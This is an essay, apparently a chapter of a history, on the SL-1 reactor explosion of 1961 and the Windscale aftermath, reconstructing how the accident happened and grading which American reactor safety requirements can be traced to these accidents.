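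The insurance problem alone would probably have forced Parliament to act. The Authority could accept unlimited liability because the Treasury backed it, but the electricity boards had to balance their accounts, and no insurer would offer them unlimited cover. The United States had already addressed this problem with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law a month before the fire. At the British bill's final stage in the Commons, Arthur Palmer, speaking for the opposition, said it "certainly had to come" (Hansard, 1959).

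Commercial power would have brought Britain a licensing law within a few years even without the fire. The fire probably brought it sooner and made a separate inspectorate harder to refuse, since the Authority had just admitted to weaknesses in its own organization. It also influenced who advised ministers on nuclear safety under the Act. Fleck chaired the advisory committee, and its members included Cockcroft and Diamond, who had served on Penney's inquiry.

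The strongest evidence against the fire as the main cause is that the Act did not apply to Windscale. Mills said the Authority's work was "mainly experimental", so inspectors would need to know as much about advanced research as its own scientists did. The Authority would instead follow the new safety codes as far as practicable and keep the licensing department informed. The argument was reasonable for a research laboratory, but Pile No. 1 produced plutonium and had caught fire during what Macmillan called a routine maintenance operation. Windscale did not need a site licence until 1971, when a new company, British Nuclear Fuels, took it over.

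## The SL-1 explosion of 1961

The Army wanted small nuclear plants for remote Arctic stations, and the AEC asked Argonne to design a prototype. The prototype, SL-1, started up at the Idaho test site in August 1958. It produced 3 megawatts of heat, some of which generated about 200 kilowatts of electricity. On the night of 3 January 1961 it exploded and killed the three servicemen who were working on it. The earlier accidents at NRX, EBR-I and Windscale had caused no immediate deaths.

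### The central rod

SL-1 boiled ordinary water in a steel vessel 4.5 feet across and 14.5 feet high. Argonne left room in the vessel for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods, in case the Army later wanted more power, but loaded only 40 assemblies and five rods. Each rod was a cross-shaped blade of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, and slid up and down in a narrow metal channel called a shroud. Rod 9 stood at the centre of the core, with the other four around it.

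Neutrons are most plentiful in the middle of a core, so an absorber has the greatest effect there. In a core as small as SL-1's, the fuel around the central rod could sustain a chain reaction almost by itself. During the first experiments in 1958, Argonne's staff made an array of just 16 assemblies critical by raising the central rod about 14 inches with the side rods fully inserted. The Atomic Energy Commission's own inquiry, published by Congress as *SL-1 Accident* (1961), concluded that raising the central rod alone could have made the full reactor critical at any time since it first started up.

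Combustion Engineering, which ran the plant, knew this too. In its interim report, *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961), its engineers estimated that the reactor was 29 mk below critical with all five rods in. Raising the central rod 17.3 inches from its zero mark would use up that margin.

### Boron strips and sticking rods

Fresh fuel has more reactivity than a reactor needs. Designers can offset the surplus with a burnable poison, a neutron absorber that gradually burns up along with the fuel. Argonne had meant to mix boron into SL-1's fuel for this purpose, but ran into difficulties and settled for thin strips of aluminium and boron welded to the sides of the fuel assemblies. It had done the same in an earlier experimental reactor, BORAX-III.

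The boron strips bowed outward between the welds. By August 1960 the staff had trouble pulling the central assemblies out by hand, and pieces of the strips fell off when they did. Large sections were already missing, and flakes had collected at the bottom of the vessel. The staff decided to stop inspecting the fuel because each inspection knocked off more boron.

Losing boron, a neutron absorber, adds reactivity. Combustion Engineering estimated that the shutdown margin with all rods in had fallen from 34 mk when the core was new to 21 mk. In November the staff put cadmium strips into two of the empty rod channels, which raised the margin to 29 mk. They were less sure how much boron had been lost. The company had inferred the loss by comparing actual control rod positions with calculated ones, and it later called the calculation too uncertain to rely on.

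The rods were also sticking. For 22 months about 2.5 percent of rod drops had gone wrong, but in the last month of operation this rose to 13 percent. In the days before the shutdown on 23 December, supervisors ordered each shift to exercise the rods, which seemed to help. But when the operators shut the reactor down, two of the five rods did not drop at all and a third fell half an inch and stuck, so the operators drove them in with motors. The company's project manager nevertheless told the inquiry that he had known of no significant trouble with the rods.

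The central rod had the best record of the five. It had dropped successfully 130 times in six months, hesitating once.

### The evening of 3 January

The staff planned to restart the reactor on 4 January. During the shutdown they wanted to place 44 assemblies of cobalt wire among the fuel plates to measure how neutrons were distributed in the core. To reach the fuel they had to take off the control rod drives, which an early shift did on the morning of 3 January. The day shift put in the wires. The evening shift, which started at 4 p.m., had to put the drives back. It consisted of a qualified chief operator, a qualified operator who worked as a mechanic, and a trainee.

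To reconnect a drive, a man screwed a handling tool to the top of the rod and raised it a little by hand. A C-clamp held the rod up while he worked. He then lifted it slightly again, took off the clamp and lowered the rod. The crew was alone at the plant, and no one was watching the instruments in the control room.

At 9:01 p.m. an alarm sounded at the site's fire stations. Firemen found no one in the support building and measured radiation of 25 roentgens an hour. Rescuers later went up to the reactor room, where the radiation was about 1,000 roentgens an hour, and found two of the men. One was still alive but died soon after they brought him out. The third man had been standing on the reactor, and a heavy plug blown from its lid had carried him upward. Recovering the remaining bodies took several days. In the first week, 22 of the people involved in the rescue and recovery received doses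 of 3 to 27 roentgens.

The building was not airtight, but it kept most of the radioactive material in. The Atomic Energy Commission's film *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* gives the release of iodine-131 as about 80 curies, 1/250 of the first official figure for Windscale.

### What happened in the vessel

The AEC hired General Electric to take the reactor apart and find out what had happened. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) gives the fullest account. The central rod rose to a position 20 inches out of the core. As it rose, the reactor became prompt critical, and its power began to multiply by 2.72 every four milliseconds. Power peaked at about 19,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the plant's normal output. The excursion released about 130 megawatt-seconds of nuclear energy, as much as SL-1 produced in 43 seconds of normal operation. The surge at NRX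 had probably released thirty times as much, but it was spread over a minute, so most of the heat had time to escape into the water.

The formula for periods above prompt critical gives the reactivity. Turned around, it reads

ρ ≈ β + ℓ / T

General Electric used a neutron lifetime ℓ of 0.000061 seconds for SL-1. With a delayed neutron fraction β of 0.007 and a period T of 0.004 seconds,

ρ ≈ 0.007 + 0.000061 / 0.004 = 0.022

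or 22 mk, three times what was needed to reach prompt critical. The formula also shows how little time there was. Power had to grow by a factor of about 50 million to get from a few hundred watts to the peak. That takes almost 18 periods, or about 70 milliseconds, which is less than the time a person needs to react to a sound.

Steam ended the excursion, as the designers would have expected from the reactor's negative coefficient. But it formed late, because SL-1's fuel plates were thick and heat took several milliseconds to travel from the uranium in the middle to the water outside. General Electric calculated that the middle of the hottest plates reached about 2,060 °C while the surface was still solid. The company took that temperature to be the boiling point of aluminium, although the accepted figure today is about 2,500 °C. Some of the plates then burst and scattered hot metal into the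 water, and a large amount of steam formed almost at once.

The steam pushed up a column of water seven feet high. Earlier that day the staff had pumped out about 250 gallons to bring the water level within range of a gauge, which left almost three feet of space between the water and the lid. The water crossed this space and struck the lid at about 160 feet per second, or 110 miles an hour. The steam's pressure had averaged about 500 pounds per square inch, but the impact produced a pressure of about 10,000.

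The blow lifted the whole vessel. The water made up about 200 parts in 1,100 of the combined mass, so when it stopped against the lid, the vessel and water together moved upward at

160 × 200 / 1,100 = 29 feet per second

The vessel broke the pipes that held it down, which slowed it to 27 feet per second, still fast enough to rise about 11 feet. Tearing loose the lining around it reduced that height by perhaps a foot. The vessel hit the overhead crane after rising nine feet, then fell back into place. General Electric calculated that less than 1 percent of the energy had gone into moving objects. It added that the most destructive effects would not have occurred in a vessel with an open top.

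### Reconstructing four milliseconds

No instrument had recorded the reactor's power. At first the investigators avoided staying in the building for long. They also kept water out of the vessel because it might have started another chain reaction. They lowered small cameras through openings in the lid, and in May 1961 they became confident that the vessel was dry. General Electric's crews then cleared the building, mostly by hand, in shifts of a few minutes. About 475 people took part. In November a crane lifted out the vessel, and a truck took it to a shielded workshop where technicians could open it by remote control.

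Investigators found four of the control rods fully inserted. The central rod was stuck at the 20-inch position because the explosion had crushed its shroud around it, and no marks suggested that it had moved afterward. Its position at the moment of the explosion is therefore the best-established fact in the reconstruction.

It is less certain how much reactivity the rod supplied at this position. General Electric estimated 24 mk, plus or minus 3, but had few measurements made with only the central rod raised. Combustion Engineering's interim estimate put prompt critical at 19.5 inches, compared with General Electric's 17.6. By Combustion Engineering's figures, a rod at 20 inches would have supplied only about 8 mk, giving a reactor period of about 50 to 60 milliseconds. The power would still have risen quickly, but such a mild excursion could hardly have vaporized fuel.

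The damage helps to decide between the two. The day shift had installed wires containing cobalt, which neutrons made radioactive. By measuring the wires, the investigators could work out how much energy each part of the core had released. They then calculated the temperatures in the fuel plates for several periods and compared the results with what was left of the plates. With a period of three milliseconds, too much fuel would have vaporized. With five, melting would have reached the surface of plates that had survived. Four milliseconds fitted best. This estimate doesn't depend on the value of the central rod, and it agrees well with General Electric's.

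The peak power is a less direct estimate than the energy and the period, because the investigators calculated it from those two figures. They used the shape of power bursts in SPERT, a series of deliberate reactor excursions at the Idaho site, and allowed for an error of about 20 percent. In the debris, chemists found aluminium oxide, which forms when hot aluminium reacts with water. The investigators estimated from the amount of oxide that this reaction had added about 24 megawatt-seconds to the nuclear energy.

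Objects on the operating floor and samples from the victims had absorbed far more neutrons than a single burst could have sent through seven feet of water. The wrecked core was too far below critical to have had a second excursion, which would have explained the excess because the first had blown the water out. General Electric instead attributed the excess to delayed neutrons from scattered fuel and from the core itself while the vessel was in the air. This explains most of the readings, but some samples of the victims' hair were still ten to a hundred times too high, and the investigators suspected contamination.

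### Why the rod rose so far

The job required the crew to lift the rod only an inch or two beyond the clamp. The main question the investigators could not answer is why it rose 20 inches.

Investigators first considered whether anything other than a man could have lifted the central rod. Explosives experts from the Stanford Research Institute examined the core and ruled out a bomb. They found no chemical residue, and a charge under the core would have raised the four side rods first because they were lighter. The same reasoning ruled out a hydrogen explosion under the lid. *AEC's Pittman Reports on the SL-1 Accident*, published in *Nucleonics*, mentioned the missing boron as an alternative cause. But a loss of boron could not have moved the rod, and raising the rod to 20 inches provided enough reactivity by itself to explain the damage.

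In May 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission's investigating board thought the least implausible explanation was that a stuck rod came free while someone was pulling hard on it. The board favored this explanation because it believed the rod must have moved about as fast as a person could lift it, which seemed unlikely in routine work unless the rod had suddenly given way.

General Electric later tested this with a full-sized copy of the rod and the tool the crew had used. Volunteers lifted the rod in various ways while instruments timed its travel from 16.7 inches, where the reactor became critical, to 20 inches.

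| Way of lifting | Time from 16.7 to 20 inches |
|---|---|
| One man, maximum effort | 46 milliseconds |
| Two men, maximum effort | 45 milliseconds |
| Stuck rod suddenly released | 56 milliseconds |
| Casual but complete withdrawal | 75 milliseconds |
| Maximum effort, tool gripped at the top | 94 milliseconds |
| Steady speed that best fits the excursion | 125 milliseconds |

Even a casual pull was faster than the accident required. These tests removed the board's main reason for favoring the stuck-rod explanation, though they did not rule it out. A man who kept pulling at full strength would have raised the rod well past 20 inches by the time the fuel burst. The rod was probably slowing down by then. The operator may have jerked it and let it coast, or he may have realized his mistake and tried to stop it. General Electric found no way to tell which.

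The central rod's record also counts against the theory that it stuck. Most witnesses blamed the rod trouble on the seals in the drives, and on the evening of the accident the men were lifting the central rod by hand, without its usual drive. The board suspected that bowed boron strips had squeezed the shrouds. Combustion Engineering replied that the central rod should then have stuck most often, because it had boron strips on every side, but it had stuck least. This is a good argument, but it came from the company that had kept the reactor running with damaged strips.

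Some later accounts claim that one of the men moved the rod deliberately, for personal reasons, but neither the board nor General Electric reported any evidence of this. There is also no evidence for the more ordinary explanation that a man was exercising the rod by hand to see whether it moved freely.

A person could destroy SL-1 by tugging on a control rod for less than half a second. A reactor like that is unsafe whether the person is careless, mistaken, startled by a rod that gives way, or malicious, so the motive matters less for the safety of other reactors than it might seem.

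### The warning from BORAX-I

Argonne had deliberately destroyed BORAX-I in much the same way in 1954. That reactor also used ordinary water and flat fuel plates, and its engineers caused the final power excursion by rapidly withdrawing a control rod.

| | BORAX-I, 1954 | SL-1, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added | 33 mk | about 24 mk |
| Period | 2.6 milliseconds | about 4 milliseconds |
| Nuclear energy released | 135 megawatt-seconds | about 130 megawatt-seconds |

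The figures for BORAX-I fit the same formula. A period of 2.6 milliseconds at 33 mk implies a neutron lifetime of about 0.00007 seconds, close to the value for SL-1. SL-1 released almost as much energy from less reactivity because its thicker plates delayed the formation of steam and a given amount of steam reduced its reactivity less.

Argonne designed SL-1 after this test, so its engineers had seen what a fast control rod withdrawal could do. The ACRS and the AEC's hazards staff reviewed the design in February 1958 and approved it. It is unclear why none of them insisted on a core that could not go critical when a single rod was withdrawn.

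Part of the reason may be that the BORAX tests reassured people. In the milder tests, steam shut the reactor down without damage, and the damage in the last test took an unusually large and sudden addition of reactivity. While SL-1 was running, motors moved its rods too slowly to cause anything similar. The danger arose only during maintenance, when a man lifted the rod by hand and nothing limited how far or how fast he could lift it. A reviewer who thought mainly about accidents in running reactors could easily miss this one. If so, the review had the same weakness as Teller's paper trial, which covered only the accidents that reviewers thought of.

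The Army also wanted a simple reactor that a small crew could run, and five rods are simpler than nine. The site was remote, which made a severe accident more tolerable to the AEC.

BORAX-I had not shown the water hammer that threw the SL-1 vessel into the air, and General Electric called it a new and unexpected effect. But nobody needed to foresee the water hammer to know that one rod should not be able to produce such an excursion, and a mechanical stop would have been enough to prevent the excursion. The Atomic Energy Commission's board said the accident it imagined could not have happened if a restraint or a procedure had limited how far or how fast the rod could move. By May 1961 Combustion Engineering had built a new type of drive that the crew could connect without lifting the rod.

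### Who was in charge

The day after the explosion, the AEC's general manager appointed a five-member investigating board led by Curtis Nelson. The board questioned the staff and sent the general manager its report in May. The AEC owned the reactor and so was investigating itself, as the reactor owners in Canada and Britain had done, but the board was harshly critical. In a covering memorandum, Nelson wrote that the core and the control rods had deteriorated so far that "a prudent operator would not have allowed operation of the reactor to continue" without a thorough review.

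This judgment concerned how the plant had been run, but the plant was shut down when the explosion happened. The board acknowledged that neither the lost boron nor the sticking rods had necessarily caused the explosion. Both were still good evidence of poor supervision. Staff at AEC headquarters had heard about the boron but had not treated it as serious, and apparently nobody there knew about the rods.

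Responsibility for SL-1 was spread over many offices. Combustion Engineering ran the plant under a contract managed by the AEC's Idaho office, but military crews worked the shifts. An Army Reactors office in Washington supervised the programme, but its officials told the board that they had no authority to give orders to Idaho. Staff from the Idaho office visited the plant regularly, but the office's safety appraisals did not cover nuclear safety. The board thought a single organization might conceivably have been more effective than the contractor and the military crew together.

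Night supervision is a clear example. The company's project manager spent only half his time in Idaho. Under an oral agreement with the AEC, the company provided no supervisor for routine night work. Its budget did not cover one, and the AEC and the Army wanted to learn how the plant would perform with only a military crew, as it would in the Arctic. On 29 November 1960 the project manager asked the AEC by letter to confirm this agreement in writing. The AEC had not replied when the reactor exploded five weeks later. Everyone involved seems to have regarded reconnecting the rods as routine, since crews had done it many times. The training manual listed the mechanical steps, and the board thought a clear warning about lifting a rod too far might have prevented the accident.

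The board also thought, less convincingly, that an audible radiation counter in the reactor room or an operator in the control room might have alerted the crew to rising power. This could have helped if someone was raising the rod slowly. But in General Electric's tests, a determined pull took the rod from fully in to 20 inches in 375 milliseconds, which is too little time for anyone to shout a warning.

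The board also found a gap in the AEC's review system. After approving the design in 1958, the ACRS and the licensing staff had no further duty to review SL-1. AEC inspectors had to visit licensed reactors but not SL-1, which had no licence. The staff had asked for a new hazards report if the plant was to run above 3 megawatts. In late 1960 the Idaho office allowed 4.7 megawatts, saying the change was not significant, and nobody consulted the reviewers. A licence would at least have brought in inspectors who did not work for the people running the plant, though it would not have guaranteed safety. An accident damaged the licensed Westinghouse Testing Reactor in April 1960, and *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* examines the two accidents together.

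Nelson's memorandum assigned immediate responsibility to the contractor, and further responsibility to the Idaho office, the reactor division and the general manager who had appointed Nelson. It specifically absolved the military crew as a group. The board had seen no evidence that the men on duty had done anything unusual, but it reached this view before anyone had opened the vessel. The rod was later found at 20 inches, which showed that someone had almost certainly lifted it much farther than the job required. This does not make the crew responsible for a reactor that allowed such a mistake.

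In June 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on radiation safety. Robert Wilson, an AEC commissioner, blamed the contractor for letting unqualified people make operating decisions. This was harsh, since the AEC itself had wanted that arrangement. According to the Idaho National Laboratory (2024), the discussion averted a separate congressional investigation of SL-1. Wilson also promised that independent groups would regularly appraise every reactor the AEC owned or licensed. The Idaho National Laboratory records a second promise, that new designs would not let a reactor become critical when a single rod moved, which is closely related to the later stuck-rod criterion. The AEC began a safety survey of its other reactors soon after the accident, and the Army continued its reactor programme.

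Mazuzan and Walker recount that labour unions criticized the AEC over the accident. The unions that opposed the Fermi reactor were still waiting for the Supreme Court's decision when SL-1 exploded. They had long objected that one agency both promoted reactors and judged their safety, and in the case of SL-1 the AEC also owned the reactor and investigated the accident. The board's findings largely support this objection, but after 1958 the people who built reactors did not have to consult the AEC's licensing staff about SL-1, so the staff had not gone easy on it to please them.

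## Which review requirements can be traced to the accidents

In June 1961, five months after SL-1 exploded, AEC commissioner Robert Wilson promised Congress that no new reactor would become critical because a single control rod moved. Few other safety requirements have such a clear origin. Some of the many others that might be attributed to the four accidents are older than the accidents, and most appear in documents that don't mention any accident.

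A link between an accident and a requirement counts here as documented if someone at the time recorded the accident as a reason for the requirement. It is plausible if the accident exposed the fault that the requirement addresses, but nobody recorded the connection and something else could explain the requirement equally well. It is unsupported if the requirement came before the accident, or if its drafting history points to a different cause.

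Most of the rules about control rods and shutdown are in the General Design Criteria. The AEC circulated drafts of these criteria in 1965 and 1967 and adopted them in 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. They state what a water-cooled power plant must achieve and leave the method to its designers.

### Control rods and shutdown

Under the stuck-rod criterion, a reactor must shut down even if its most effective control rod fails to go in. With every rod in, the reactor must therefore be below critical by more than the reactivity that this one rod controls. SL-1 fell far short of this requirement. Combustion Engineering estimated that the reactor was 29 mk below critical with all five rods in, and General Electric estimated that it was about 24 mk above critical with the central rod raised 20 inches. By these estimates, the central rod controlled at least 53 mk, nearly twice the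 29 mk margin.

A reactor with one rod stuck outside the core is in the same state as a reactor from which someone has just pulled that rod, so Wilson's promise was equivalent to the stuck-rod criterion. The link between the criterion and SL-1 is therefore documented, at least as a commitment about the AEC's future designs.

The link between that promise and the licensing rules is less certain. Criterion 29 of the 1967 draft called for enough margin to keep the reactor below critical with its most effective rod fully withdrawn. The final version is vaguer, requiring "appropriate margin" for stuck rods in normal operation (Criterion 26) and in accidents (Criterion 27). Neither criterion mentions SL-1, and designers had other reasons to worry about rods, such as the frequent jams at NRX. The NRX accident itself was a poor argument for allowing for only one stuck rod, since several rods failed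 together.

Criterion 28 limits how much reactivity a control system can add, and how fast, so that an accident cannot break the reactor's cooling system or damage the core so badly that water can no longer cool it. The criterion lists accidents that designers must consider, including a rod that the reactor's own pressure ejects, a rod that drops out of the core, and a broken steam pipe. The list does not include a man lifting a rod by hand, as happened at SL-1. A link between SL-1 and the criterion is still plausible because the accident showed how much harm one rod could do, but the deliberate excursions in BORAX-I and SPERT had already given designers data on the same danger.

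The case for tracing a requirement to NRX is stronger for independent shutdown, which the original reactor lacked and the rebuilt one had. The American criteria contain similar ideas. Criterion 21 requires a protection system that operators can test, Criterion 22 requires independence within that system, and Criterion 24 requires the system to be separate from the equipment that controls the reactor in normal operation. Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling reactivity, based on different principles.

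The AEC knew what had happened at Chalk River, but no American document from the time derives these rules from it. An engineer arguing for independent and tested shutdown systems in the 1960s could have cited the French experimental reactor Alizé as easily as NRX. In March 1960 Alizé reached nearly 10 megawatts, although it was designed to run at 100 watts or less. Thompson and Beckerley (1964), in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, describe how an experimenter working alone withdrew a rod too far. Someone had mistakenly switched off the short-period trip, which shuts the reactor down when power rises too fast, and the high-power trip did not work. Heating of the uranium stopped the rise. The first warning came from the instruments of the reactor next door, and about 70 seconds passed between the peak and the manual scram.

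### Feedback

Criterion 11 requires that, while the reactor is producing power, the combined prompt effects of a rapid rise in reactivity tend to counteract that rise. The 1967 draft more directly prohibited a positive overall power coefficient.

EBR-I would have failed the final version of this test, because its bowing fuel rods added reactivity at once and the opposing effect came late. The test fits the accident well, but reactor physicists had little need of the accident to learn that quick feedback matters more than slow feedback in a fast excursion. North Carolina State College had already chosen a design with a strongly negative coefficient before EBR-I melted.

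Direct evidence links an accident to the review of one reactor, Fermi. The ACRS cited EBR-I in its June 1956 letter about Fermi, so the accident changed that review and the company had to address it. Extending the link to the general rule of 1971 requires assuming that its drafters had the accident in mind.

### The siting rule of 1962

The first formal American rule on reactor sites, Part 100 of the AEC's regulations, has the best-documented history of all these requirements. The commissioners approved it on 23 March 1962. (Mazuzan and Walker date its publication to 1 June, but the Code of Federal Regulations gives 12 April.)

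An applicant had to assume a large release of fission products into the containment building and then determine three distances from the reactor. The first was to the edge of an exclusion area under the operator's control. A person standing there for the first two hours of the accident could receive a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The second was to the outer edge of a surrounding low population zone, where the same limits applied to a person who stayed until the whole radioactive cloud had passed. The third was to the nearest centre of more than 25,000 people, which had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of the low population zone.

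The AEC published a worked example separately as Technical Information Document 14844, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962). It starts with the maximum credible accident for a water-cooled reactor, in which a major pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam, and the fuel melts. All of the noble gases, half of the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solid fission products escape into the building. Half of the released iodine then sticks to surfaces, and the building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents each day.

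For iodine-131 the arithmetic is short. A reactor that has run for a long time contains about 25,100 curies for each megawatt of heat. Iodine-131 decays at 8.6 percent a day, much faster than it leaks, so most of it never gets out. The amount that does is

25,100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.086) = 72 curies per megawatt

With its containment intact, a plant producing 1,500 megawatts of heat would release about 108,000 curies, roughly five times the first official figure for Windscale. DiNunno and colleagues assumed a light wind that never changed direction and weather that kept the cloud concentrated. For such a plant, they calculated an exclusion distance of 0.88 miles, a low population zone reaching 13.3 miles, and a distance of 17.7 miles to the nearest population centre.

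None of the release fractions came from an accident. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Clifford Beck, head of the AEC's hazards staff, negotiated the figures with the ACRS. DiNunno and colleagues say the amount a real accident would release is unpredictable. They note that earlier analyses had assumed a release of about 10 percent of the total radioactivity, which experiments suggested was somewhat high. Their own assumptions come to about 15 percent. They name no accident in the text or references.

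They appeal to experience once, to reassure the reader. They write that experience to date, "though limited", confirmed that a serious accident was exceedingly unlikely in any reactor that the AEC had approved or was likely to approve for construction. This was fourteen months after the accident at SL-1, whose design the ACRS had approved.

Recent accidents also had little influence on the type of accident DiNunno and colleagues chose. NRX, EBR-I and SL-1 all failed through excess reactivity. DiNunno and colleagues considered an excursion that burst the pipes, but thought the reactor's controls and pressure-relief valves would have to fail first. At SL-1 the valves made no difference, because the damage took milliseconds. Two years later, however, Thompson and Beckerley thought that reactivity accidents had the greatest potential for serious effects in most reactors, because they can break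 several barriers at once.

The AEC had been working towards the rule since 1958. Its reviewers had endorsed a site for a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota, and the commissioners asked the ACRS whether it was judging sites consistently. Beck proposed a list of factors, including minimum distances, and the AEC published it for comment in May 1959. Industry disliked the list so much that the AEC withdrew it.

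AEC staff informally turned down a reactor site at Jamestown, New York, and city officials complained that the requirements had changed since they first discussed the plan. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took up the complaint, and AEC chairman John McCone told it in April 1960 that siting criteria would come soon. He wanted to satisfy the Joint Committee without separate hearings on siting.

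SL-1 exploded during the last stage of the argument between Beck's staff and the ACRS. The commissioners met the committee in early January 1961. The committee's new chairman, Theos Thompson, worked out a compromise with the AEC's licensing chief, Harold Price, on 17 January, and the committee revised it on 28 January. The revisions survive in *Reactor Site Criteria*, a marked-up Atomic Energy Commission draft. If the explosion had changed anyone's view of reactor sites, the change would probably appear in this draft, but the committee was worried that applicants and the public would treat approximate numbers as firm limits, so it wanted the document to be a guide instead of a rule.

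One passage in the draft may stem partly from an earlier accident. It calls for more isolation when a reactor is novel and has no prototype, with the distance depending on how uncertain the reactor's behaviour is. Harvey Brooks of the ACRS had made a very similar argument about Fermi after EBR-I melted. However, the draft mentions neither reactor, and the final rule let applicants use engineered safeguards as well as distance to compensate for inexperience.

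Industry had more visible influence. A subcommittee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, rewrote the criteria in 1961 to give more weight to engineering and less to isolation. Mazuzan and Walker compared the texts and found that the AEC had copied whole sections of the Forum's version. The distances in the criteria also had to agree with sites the AEC had already approved. For the Dresden plant in Illinois, the calculated and actual exclusion distances were both half a mile. Indian Point's actual distance was 0.3 miles, less than the calculated 0.48, but the plant had a double containment.

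Reactors were given containment so that they could be built closer to towns, and once reviewers trusted it, they could accept a smaller exclusion area. The 1948 formula gave a 1,500-megawatt reactor an exclusion radius of 12.2 miles. The 1962 calculation gave one-fourteenth of that distance, even though the permitted dose at the boundary had fallen from 300 roentgens to 25 rem. This reduction counts against the view that the accidents frightened regulators into demanding more distance.

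### The thyroid dose

Judging by the record, the thyroid limit in Part 100 more likely came from the review of the Elk River plant than from the Windscale fire, although iodine was the main danger to people living near the fire. In 1958 the company behind the plant calculated that a person at the edge of the exclusion area could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid in eight hours. Both the AEC's staff and the ACRS feared that accepting such a dose would set much too high a standard, but that summer they endorsed the site, with conditions on the containment and on buying more land. In the autumn, after the commissioners had asked about its standards, the ACRS discussed whether it could accept a small chance of exposing twenty-five people to 4,800 rem.

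That November Beck said he would be concerned about any dose above 200 rem, but by August 1960 his draft had 300. The whole-body limit of 25 rem came from the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose that a national committee recommended for radiation workers. No comparable figure existed for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker call the 300 rem limit "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory noted that thyroid limits were usually six times whole-body limits, which would have given 150 rem. The AEC kept 300 but described it more cautiously over time. In the draft of early 1961, the staff believed both limits to be "conservative". By March 1962 DiNunno and colleagues were calling them reference values and denied that they were acceptable emergency doses for the public.

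The calculation also leaves out contaminated milk, the most distinctive feature of the Windscale accident. DiNunno and colleagues counted radiation from the building and iodine that people breathed in. They assumed that none of the iodine settled on the ground, which raises the dose from breathing but ignores the iodine that reaches milk through grass and cows. A reviewer who had based the limit on the fire would hardly have left out milk, since the fire contaminated it across 200 square miles of farmland.

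### Procedures, operators and reports

The inquiries into Windscale and SL-1 both found fault with the operators' written instructions. The AEC added a general requirement for written instructions to its licensing rules in 1970, in Appendix B to Part 50. Appendix B is a quality assurance rule that covers design and manufacture as well as maintenance, and defective components alone gave the AEC enough reason to want it. Hazards summary reports had also included a plan of operation in the early 1950s, before either accident. SL-1 may have made reviewers read such plans more carefully, but there seems to be no record of it.

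The question is easier to settle for operator licensing. Congress put it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, over the AEC's objections. Of the four accidents, only NRX had happened by then. Senator Bricker's argument was about an operator pulling the wrong lever. Someone had pressed the wrong button during the NRX accident at Chalk River, but there is no sign that Bricker mentioned it.

The rules for compulsory reporting did not come from the AEC's handling of EBR-I, though it was a good argument for them. In 1955, before the meltdown, the AEC had asked its new hazards staff to plan for investigating major accidents. By the end of 1960, its radiation regulations required licensees to notify it of serious incidents. The modern requirement to telephone the regulator promptly about significant events at a power plant dates from 1980 and followed the Three Mile Island accident.

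| Requirement | General American text | Accident credited | Best evidence | Rival cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-rod criterion | Draft of 1967; Criteria 26 and 27 (1971) | SL-1 | Wilson's promise of June 1961 | Sticking rods in earlier reactors | Documented as a promise, plausible as a licensing rule |
| Limit on the reactivity one rod can add | Criterion 28 (1971) | SL-1 | The same promise | BORAX-I and SPERT tests | Plausible |
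| Independent and testable shutdown | Criteria 21, 22, 24 and 26 (1971) | NRX | Changes to NRX itself | Alizé and similar failures | Plausible |
| Negative power feedback | Criterion 11 (1971) | EBR-I | ACRS letter of June 1956 | Older preference for self-limiting designs | Documented for Fermi, plausible as a general rule |
| Containment and distance | Part 100 (1962) | Windscale, SL-1 | None | Pressure to build near cities | Unsupported |
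| Thyroid dose limit | Part 100 (1962) | Windscale | None | Elk River | Unsupported |
| Written maintenance procedures | Appendix B (1970) | Windscale, SL-1 | Findings of the two inquiries | Quality assurance in manufacture | Plausible |
| Operator licensing | Atomic Energy Act (1954) | NRX, SL-1 | None | Congress's concern about operator error | Unsupported |
| Incident reporting | Radiation rules by 1960; prompt reports from 1980 | EBR-I, SL-1 | None | Radiation protection; Three Mile Island | Unsupported |

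### How the lessons travelled

A table of written rules probably understates the accidents' effect. From 1957 the ACRS had to review every reactor application, and its members could ask an applicant about sticking control rods even if no regulation covered them. If the applicant changed the design in response, the lesson was applied without a written rule. The AEC did not rush to write such rules. In September 1960 a working group under Beck advised it to issue general guides and not to standardize reactor designs or components yet.

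Committee members learned about some accidents from in-person briefings, such as the one David Okrent gave a subcommittee on EBR-I. Published reports reached a wider audience. For example, Captain A. Nelson Tardiff of the AEC wrote *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* for an international symposium in Vienna in May 1962.

Thompson did the most to collect these reports in one place. His survey of accidents and destructive tests, in the book he and Beckerley prepared under the AEC's auspices, covers accidents in experimental assemblies, excursions in reactors, and fuel failures. He counted nine reactor cores that had been seriously damaged or destroyed, two of them in deliberate tests. He also sorted the accidents by cause, and the same accident can appear under several causes. SL-1, for example, is listed under manual withdrawal of control rods, instruments that were switched off,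 and people working where a chain reaction could start. NRX, EBR-I and Windscale all appear under positive feedback, a broad heading, since the feedback at Windscale came largely from heat and fire.

Thompson wanted the survey to prevent repeat accidents, and SL-1 was his main example. By his count, it was the third accident in which someone had withdrawn a rod by hand, though most people thought it was the first. He thought such accidents had recurred partly because "no one has bothered to set down the lesson" after the earlier ones.

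His own tables suggest that writing it down might not have been enough. They include an accident in June 1952 at Argonne, the laboratory that later designed SL-1, in which someone withdrew the central control rod of an experimental assembly, ZPR-1, by hand. The excursion produced about 1.2 × 10^17 fissions, or roughly 4 megawatt-seconds of energy, a thirtieth of the amount released at SL-1. It irradiated four people, two heavily enough to risk radiation sickness. Argonne knew about this accident without a survey. Perhaps its designers thought of ZPR-1 as a laboratory experiment and SL-1 as a power plant, and did not see that a crew doing maintenance on SL-1 would turn it into something like ZPR-1.

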